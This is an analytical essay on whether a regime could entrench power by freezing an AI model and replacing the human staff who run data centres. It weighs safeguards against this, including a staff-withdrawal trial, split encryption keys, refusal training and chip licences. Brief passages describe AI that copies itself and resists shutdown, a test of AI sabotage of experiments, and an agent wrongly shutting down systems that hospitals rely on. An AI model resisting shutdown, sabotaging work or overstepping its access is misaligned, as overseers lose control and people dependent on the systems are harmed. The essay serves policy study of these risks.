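The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scored about 126 in Epoch's data, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If a regime froze Fable 5.2, then in about three and a half years the model would be as far behind the best models as GPT-4 is now. This is only a rough guide, since Epoch changed its statistical method in 2026 (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

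A regime could start with a larger lead, because companies don't always release their best models. If its model were 7 points above the best public one, open-weight models would need about 13 months to match it. Progress elsewhere might also slow if the freeze stopped the leading company from improving its models, since a level is easier to reach once somebody else has shown it is possible.

A government that stops improving its technology can be secure until a stronger outsider arrives. Finnveden and colleagues cite Jared Diamond's account of Japan, which almost completely suppressed the use of guns during its long isolation. When an American fleet visited in 1853, the government had reason to rearm, and it fell 15 years later.

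### Nuclear weapons and control of chips

A regime with weaker AI might still be able to deter an invasion with nuclear weapons, since an opponent's better AI would not make those weapons less destructive. North Korea is far poorer than South Korea, but its nuclear weapons make attacking it extremely dangerous.

But few regimes have nuclear weapons, and a threat to use them over a stolen database or a week of disrupted bank payments is hard to believe. Better AI might help a rival find hidden missile launchers or interfere with orders to fire. The regime would also need crews to maintain and launch its missiles, and those crews could refuse.

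The regime could also try to keep chips away from its rivals. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. An American regime would therefore start in a strong position, unlike a regime almost anywhere else.

Even the American position might not last, because new AI computing capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the regime stopped adding chips and every other country's stock grew at that rate, the rest of the world would overtake it in about a year, and China alone would in a little over two. China would probably take longer because American export controls limit the chips it can buy. The regime could also keep adding chips of the old design if it could still make or buy them.

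### Opponents who study the system

People inside the country could get better models too, and they would need to learn how to beat only one system. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users.

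A regime that stopped updating its software would always be in those users' position. Each fix the rest of the world published would show opponents where to attack. The regime's operators could install these fixes, but they would themselves have to find the holes in its surveillance software, and opponents with better models might find them first.

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones in this field. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM 5.3 was level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute estimated the lag at four to seven months.

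Weights are also easy to smuggle. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte if each weight occupies one byte, and a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Running the model is harder because it takes a server full of expensive chips, which a regime could look for. Opponents could instead run smaller models on ordinary computers or connect to a service abroad, though the police might trace the connection.

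Like a successful jailbreak, a trick that fooled the regime's cameras would keep working until somebody blocked it. If smugglers found that one camera failed to recognise anyone carrying a certain kind of umbrella, they could use it to get past every other camera running the same model.

Using several different models would make such tricks harder to find, but it would also create more false alarms. If the regime used five models and stopped anyone flagged by at least one of them, a smuggler would have to fool all five. But if each model wrongly flagged 1 per cent of people and the models' errors were independent, the five together would wrongly flag about 5 per cent. In a city of a million, that would be about 49,000 innocent people, compared with 10,000 for one model.

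Better models wouldn't give opponents an army, though. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution could focus on keeping others from getting highly destructive weapons or building a rival military. It could also learn from each mistake it noticed. A regime that already controls the police might only need to find the organisers of a revolt, and its frozen model might be good enough for that even if it missed many smugglers.

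### When the model's knowledge goes out of date

A model's training text ends on a certain date, so a model frozen in 2026 would lack later facts, such as which generals had been promoted by 2031, which laws had changed or which new drones neighbouring countries had bought. Search software can supply many of these facts by finding relevant documents and giving them to the model along with the question. The model can then use a current list of generals without any change to its weights.

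Search is less useful when the model has no sign that it needs to look something up. Chinese internet users have written "May 35th" to mean 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, to get past censors. A model trained before people invented such a code might treat it as a typo. An official who understood the code could add it to a list, but people would soon invent another. Opponents could also plant false documents for the search software to find.

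Light retraining, often called fine-tuning, adjusts the model's weights using a small amount of recent text. It could teach the model new slang or the names of new weapons. But somebody has to choose the text and test the result, and the changes can damage other skills or make the model less obedient. The regime would have to choose between a model that becomes outdated and one that might start to behave differently.

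Finnveden and colleagues mention an extreme way to avoid this choice by halting technological and social change so that the AI never faces a new situation. A regime could slow change at home, but not in countries it doesn't control. Its AI would therefore probably stay useful longest in areas such as taxation, where the regime writes the rules. It would become outdated much sooner in cyber defence, where foreigners keep inventing new methods.

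### Borrowing progress or starting again

A regime could avoid falling further behind by switching to new open-weight models from abroad as they are released. If the gap between open-weight and closed models remained at 8 points, the regime would stay about seven months behind the best closed models without employing any researchers. It would still need engineers to install each new model and test it on the old chips. It would also have to trust a foreign model that might refuse its orders or have a hidden loyalty to someone else. The developers could also stop publishing their weights at any time.

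The regime could also resume research later, if AI systems can do it without humans by then. After a three-year freeze, its AI would be 42 points behind the best closed model. If that model's developer kept gaining 14 points a year and the regime gained 28, the regime would need another three years to catch up. It could save time by copying published methods, but the developer would probably have more chips.

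Restarting might therefore do more to keep a regime ahead of its domestic opponents than to help it catch a foreign state. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant group could start by investing enough to stay secure for a few decades, rather than centuries, and use that time to extend its control. A weaker regime could plan the same way over five or ten years, but only if its rivals left it alone for that long.

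### What if everyone stopped?

An international halt to AI progress would remove most of the disadvantage of relying on AI that no longer improves. If every country stopped on the same day, a regime with the best model would keep its lead. If the halt applied only to the most advanced models, less capable ones could catch up with the regime's model but not overtake it. Opponents could still learn the model's weaknesses, and its knowledge would still become outdated, but nobody could use a much better model against the regime.

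Enforcing a halt could also help such a regime. Governments would probably have to monitor large collections of chips, and a regime could use the same monitoring to keep computing power away from its opponents.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. His main worry is AI that nobody knows how to make safe, and he thinks learning how will take many years. He doesn't think the United States can slow down alone for that long, because its lead over China is much too short. If negotiations failed and China's government seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

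Supporters of a halt could answer that its timing matters. If the halt came before AI and robots could replace soldiers, officials and technicians, a regime would still need those people, and they could still refuse orders. If progress continued, the regime might eventually need none of them. Inspectors checking data centres for banned training might also notice preparations for a coup. These answers would be much weaker if the halt came after AI could do the soldiers' work, or if the regime controlled the inspectors.

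### How a lawful slowdown differs from a freeze

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He proposes a slower pace instead, with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. Under the proposal, as Lifland quotes it, the government could also block dangerous models, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

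These delays are very short compared with a regime's freeze. Lifland's group estimates that the waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, a delay Amodei calls "very substantial". In the group's model, this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Even if all AI progress stopped for six weeks, the loss would be about 1.6 points on Epoch's index, compared with 70 points for a five-year freeze.

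A lawful slowdown also leaves other people with power over it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a defined administrative process, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. He also wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Voters could replace a government that misused these powers, and engineers who disagreed could resign. A regime, by contrast, would decide for itself when to stop improving its AI and whether to start again, and it could punish anyone who built something better.

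The same laws could be dangerous if a regime captured the government, because officials who can block an unsafe model can also block one the opposition wants to use. Lifland thinks disputed decisions are unavoidable while methods for assessing risk are so poor, but he would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to judge their own models. Published reasons, fixed expiry dates and independent courts would make it harder for a government to turn a temporary slowdown into a permanent ban on its opponents' AI.

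## How could anyone tell that the operators are no longer needed?

The most direct test would be to keep an AI data centre's staff on hand for several months, let them intervene only to prevent harm, and count how often they did. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have thresholds for AI that can automate AI research, but none has one for AI that can keep running without its staff.

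### What the companies' thresholds cover

Each company has a safety framework, which lists dangerous abilities and the precautions the company plans to take if its models acquire them. The table compares what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) say about automated research.

| Company | AI replaces researchers | AI speeds up progress |
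|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" | Double the normal rate |
| OpenAI | "A superhuman research-scientist agent" | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google | AI "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers" improving AI at Google | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

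Reaching either of a company's thresholds calls for stronger precautions. For example, if a model reached OpenAI's higher threshold, the company would halt development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Its lower threshold is for a model that helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would.

Anthropic also names energy, robotics and weapons as fields where automated research could upset the balance of power. For now it evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. Even an evaluation of robotics research would measure whether AI can design better robots, not whether robots can replace a broken pump.

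The closest any of them comes to the operators' work is what OpenAI calls autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and get the resources to "maintain and scale its own operations". OpenAI is still studying this risk and doesn't yet track it as closely as automated research. It also has in mind a model that causes severe harm by breaking the law. A model that rented servers with stolen money might qualify even if it depended on the cloud company's technicians for every repair.

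In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise its framework. The changes it described concern monitoring, security and making models behave as intended. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has four categories of risk: cyber attack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes other ways to track automation, including how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes on computing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reviews the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish and points out that none shows whether staff still understand the work. Neither company has said what figure would make it limit automation.

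*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises OpenAI's success rates for its agents. These rates cover individual tasks and don't show how long agents could keep an existing service running.

### Why a test of research could miss the change

Suppose the regime with 10,000 chips freezes its model and replaces its 40 operators with AI agents and soldiers who follow the agents' instructions. The model doesn't improve and no AI does any research, so there is no faster progress for anyone to notice. But the original operators can no longer stop the AI by walking out.

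The opposite could happen too, since a company could reach its research threshold while robots still couldn't repair a server.

Cost limits could also hide the fact that operators are no longer needed. Anthropic counts its researchers as replaceable only if AI could do their work for no more than about five times what they cost, and Google's limit is roughly what they cost. Suppose a company applied Anthropic's limit to forty operators paid $150,000 each, or $6 million a year in total. If AI and robots could do their work for $60 million a year, the company would conclude that it still needed the operators, because its limit would be about $30 million. But a regime with $400 million worth of chips might pay $60 million a year to stop depending on people who could refuse.

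The number of operators needed depends on the site as well as the model, so a company can't determine it by testing the model alone. The same model might manage a building with spare pumps, a full storeroom and racks designed for robots, but fail in an older building with tangled cables.

### Mapping the people AI depends on

In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Cotra suggests first finding out how automated TSMC's factories and the power stations are now, then doing the same for the rest of the AI stack. Researchers would record what people do and what robots do at each stage. She wants to know how many people could die tomorrow without affecting the AI. If her forecast of self-sufficient AI is right, these records should show machines taking over more of the work within a few years.

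Lee would watch humanoid robots especially closely, because he expects that more specialised machines will still leave people to do the last part of many jobs. A map that showed only the percentage of work automated could therefore make AI look almost independent even if every site still needed a person.

The map would need several numbers for each job to be useful for studying refusal. For server repair at the regime's site, it might show that ten people do the work now, four could keep up with urgent repairs, 300 people nearby have the skills, and the site could go a month without any repairs. For the network, it might show that only two people understand the settings and that a serious mistake could stop the site in minutes. Adding the jobs together would hide the regime's dependence on those two people.

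The map would go out of date quickly, and companies might not want to reveal where they are vulnerable. A regulator could collect the details in confidence and publish only the number of people each part of the stack needs.

### A list of research tasks that includes some operations

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a starting point for the software work. The O\*NET database describes about 1,000 American occupations, but too broadly to track AI research. Epoch AI therefore listed more than 60 tasks at leading AI companies and rated each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement).

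The "Run" category has three parts: watching training runs and correcting problems, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service that answers users' requests stable. The last two are close to what operators would do in a freeze. OpenAI used this list to classify its agents' work, so it could presumably publish separate results for those two parts.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, and an average could mislead. Suppose a site has ten essential tasks, and AI scores 5 on nine of them and 3 on the tenth. The average is 4.8, but at level 3 a person still makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. If everyone who could do that refused, the work would stop. The list covers a company's research work, so it would also need the tasks done by electricians, cooling engineers and power-plant crews.

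### A trial without the staff

A staff-withdrawal trial would test all of this work together. Suppose an independent body runs one at a site like the regime's, with 10,000 chips and about 40 staff. The site serves a frozen model to people who can switch to another data centre if the site fails. Before the trial, the staff record the model's answers to several thousand questions, fill the storeroom, and give the AI agents the manuals and access they need. The agents and any robots then run the site for 90 days while the staff watch from a control room.

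The staff may intervene only to prevent harm, such as an injury, a fire, a flood or a serious security breach, and must let the service fail if the failure is harmless. For dangerous behaviour by the agents, the trial could use a rule from OpenAI. The company's monitoring system alerts staff when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

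A referee from outside the company would decide whether each intervention was necessary. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI for publishing GPT-5.5 safety results in which self-improvement was the only closely tracked risk with no outside evaluators. A company with a commercial interest in the result shouldn't judge its own trial of withdrawing staff either.

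The trial would produce three results:

1. Days of service. A day counts if the site answers at least 95 per cent of requests on time and the model's answers to the recorded questions haven't noticeably changed.

2. Interventions. The referee records what went wrong, what the staff did, and how long it took. OpenAI already counts interventions in its agents' research tasks.

3. The skill each intervention needed, on the scale below.

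| Level | Who could do it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anyone following spoken instructions | Push a loose plug back in |
| 1 | Somebody with a week's training | Replace a power supply |
| 2 | A qualified tradesperson | Repair a circuit breaker |
| 3 | A specialist in the equipment or software | Find a bug in the serving software |
| 4 | Somebody who knows this particular site | Undo an undocumented network setting |

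The referee could measure the level instead of guessing it. If a problem can safely wait, a volunteer at the lowest plausible level tries to fix it with instructions from the AI. If that fails, someone from the next level up tries.

The three results should stay separate. Suppose site A needs 30 interventions, all at level 0 or 1, while site B needs only three, one of them at level 4. A regime could run site A with a few soldiers. Site B would stop without one particular engineer, even though its lower count makes it seem closer to running itself.

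The last days of the trial should include a complete shutdown and restart, since a site might go 90 days without one. The referee could also introduce rare but serious faults, such as a wrong network setting that disables every copy of the model at once.

Even a perfect result at one site would prove little about rare problems. If problems that need a specialist occur at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*), which is 5 per cent when *rt* is about 3. A trial of 90 days, about a quarter of a year, could therefore see no such problems even if they occurred roughly 12 times a year. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a site needs a specialist no more than once a year would take about three years, or 90 days at each of 12 similar sites.

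### What the trial would miss

A ninety-day trial covers about 2.5 per cent of the ten years that a large stock of chips might last. Pumps, batteries and chips that worked throughout the trial could fail more often later. Testing some older sites would help, but no site has run today's chips for ten years.

The trial also leaves outside suppliers in place. The power-station crew would still work, gas would still arrive, and software companies would still publish security fixes. A stricter version could stop deliveries and updates for 90 days. But nobody could safely remove the people who run a public electricity grid, so evidence about them would have to come from Cotra's map.

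The biggest difference from a real refusal is that the staff would be helping. They would hand over the passwords and leave everything in good order, whereas angry engineers might do neither. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes a related test in which a company checks whether its safeguards would catch an AI system told to sabotage experiments. Similarly, a few engineers could plan a hostile departure and leave faults that the referee knew how to reverse, though they would still have to avoid the most destructive kinds of sabotage.

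Publishing the results could help a regime decide when it was safe to dismiss its operators. But if a company ran the trial in secret, its leaders might be the only people who knew that their staff had lost this power. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the three results and keep the technical details confidential.

### Splitting the authority to run AI

If trials showed that sites could soon run without their staff, governments and companies would need other ways to ensure that a regime still needs somebody's consent. Forethought argues that protections against AI-enabled coups must be in place before AI can meaningfully help with one. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but thinks some would be hard for a leader to remove alone, and that leaders may not attempt a coup without a clear opportunity.

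One option is to divide control among independent bodies, such as the company, a court and a regulator. The weights could be encrypted so that a site could load them only if, say, three of five bodies supplied their keys. If each body had a 30 per cent chance of complying with a regime and they decided independently, the regime would have a 16 per cent chance of getting at least three keys. Requiring all five would cut that to 0.2 per cent. But if each body were unreachable 5 per cent of the time, a lawful operator who needed all five keys would fail on 23 per cent of attempts, compared with 0.1 per cent if three were enough.

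Companies already use or recommend weaker versions. Anthropic's security controls for access to weights include approval by several people, according to its published record of changes to its scaling policy (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also recommends that once AI can automate research, companies should have controls strong enough to stop even the chief executive from getting round their rules on using it. It makes this recommendation for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it alone. Google recommends security that prevents anyone from getting access alone once AI is substantially speeding up progress. Forethought suggests that armed forces buy AI from several providers and make sure no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

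The main objection is that a regime might capture all five bodies together. If one president appointed all their heads, five keys might be no safer than one. The keys also give no protection once somebody has an unencrypted copy of the weights, and a running site already holds such a copy in its chips' memory.

### Protecting people who refuse

The law could also protect engineers who refuse to help with an unlawful seizure of power. It could forbid employers from dismissing, suing or blacklisting them, and guarantee their pay while a court considered the case. If a regime needed only a fifth of its operators, protecting engineers who refused together would matter more than protecting individuals.

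Existing protections mostly cover people who report problems. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, protects certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks. Anthropic has a policy against retaliation for reporting breaches of its scaling policy, and an update published in March 2026 added reporting channels and a way to raise concerns informally. An engineer who reports a problem but keeps working still does the work a regime needs.

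A regime that had seized power could ignore the law or replace the judges, so legal protection would probably do most good earlier, while courts still worked and a leader was finding out who would go along. Somebody would also have to decide which orders were unlawful. The power workers in Northern Ireland, for example, helped to bring down an elected government. The protection would achieve little once a regime no longer needed the engineers.

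### AI systems that decline to help

If AI agents take over the operators' work, developers could train the agents to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, as human operators could. Anthropic already asks this of Claude. Forethought recommends that all developers adopt such rules and write them into government contracts. It also recommends that AI systems that do research refuse to give new models secret loyalties, and that several independent groups test whether the rules work.

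A regime with the weights could train the refusal out of the model. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for training that departs from Claude's constitution. The search might expose such an attempt inside the company, but not one by a regime that had taken the weights elsewhere.

It is also harder for an AI agent to refuse operating work than to refuse to help plan a coup, because a request to restart a server or replace a pump looks the same under a lawful government as under one that took power illegally. The agent would have to judge from inside a data centre that its owners had seized power, then stop doing ordinary maintenance. If it were wrong, perhaps because somebody had fooled it with false news reports, it might shut down a system that hospitals relied on.

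### Chips with expiring licences

Another approach would make the chips depend on somebody outside the regime. Each chip would contain a secure component that checks for a valid licence, and the chip would stop or slow down when its licence expired. An outside body would renew licences by signing them with a secret key. The chip could check the signature without an internet connection, so researchers call one version of this idea offline licensing.

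Suppose the regime's 10,000 chips had 90-day licences with expiry dates spread evenly over time. If the outside body stopped renewing them on the day of a coup, the regime would lose about 111 chips a day. Half would be gone after 45 days and all after 90. A freeze would last three months instead of ten years, however loyal the operators were. But if the coup took three weeks, more than three quarters of the chips would still be working when it ended. Shorter licences would act faster, although a brief fault at the outside body could disable lawful users' chips too.

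Licensing AI chips is still mainly a proposal, though many chips already check signatures on their basic software before they start. It would not affect chips without the secure component, and a regime might tamper with the component or steal the signing key. Nvidia has publicly opposed building remote "kill switches" into its chips, partly because hackers could exploit them.

The most serious objection is that expiring licences give power to whoever issues them. An issuer could threaten to switch off a foreign government's AI during a trade dispute, or refuse licences to a political party's supporters. A regime that took control of the issuer could license only its own chips, shutting down rival AI systems that might have threatened it. Requiring signatures from bodies in several countries would make these abuses harder. But few governments would let foreigners decide whether their military's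 computers kept working, and governments that could make their own chips would probably leave the licensing out.
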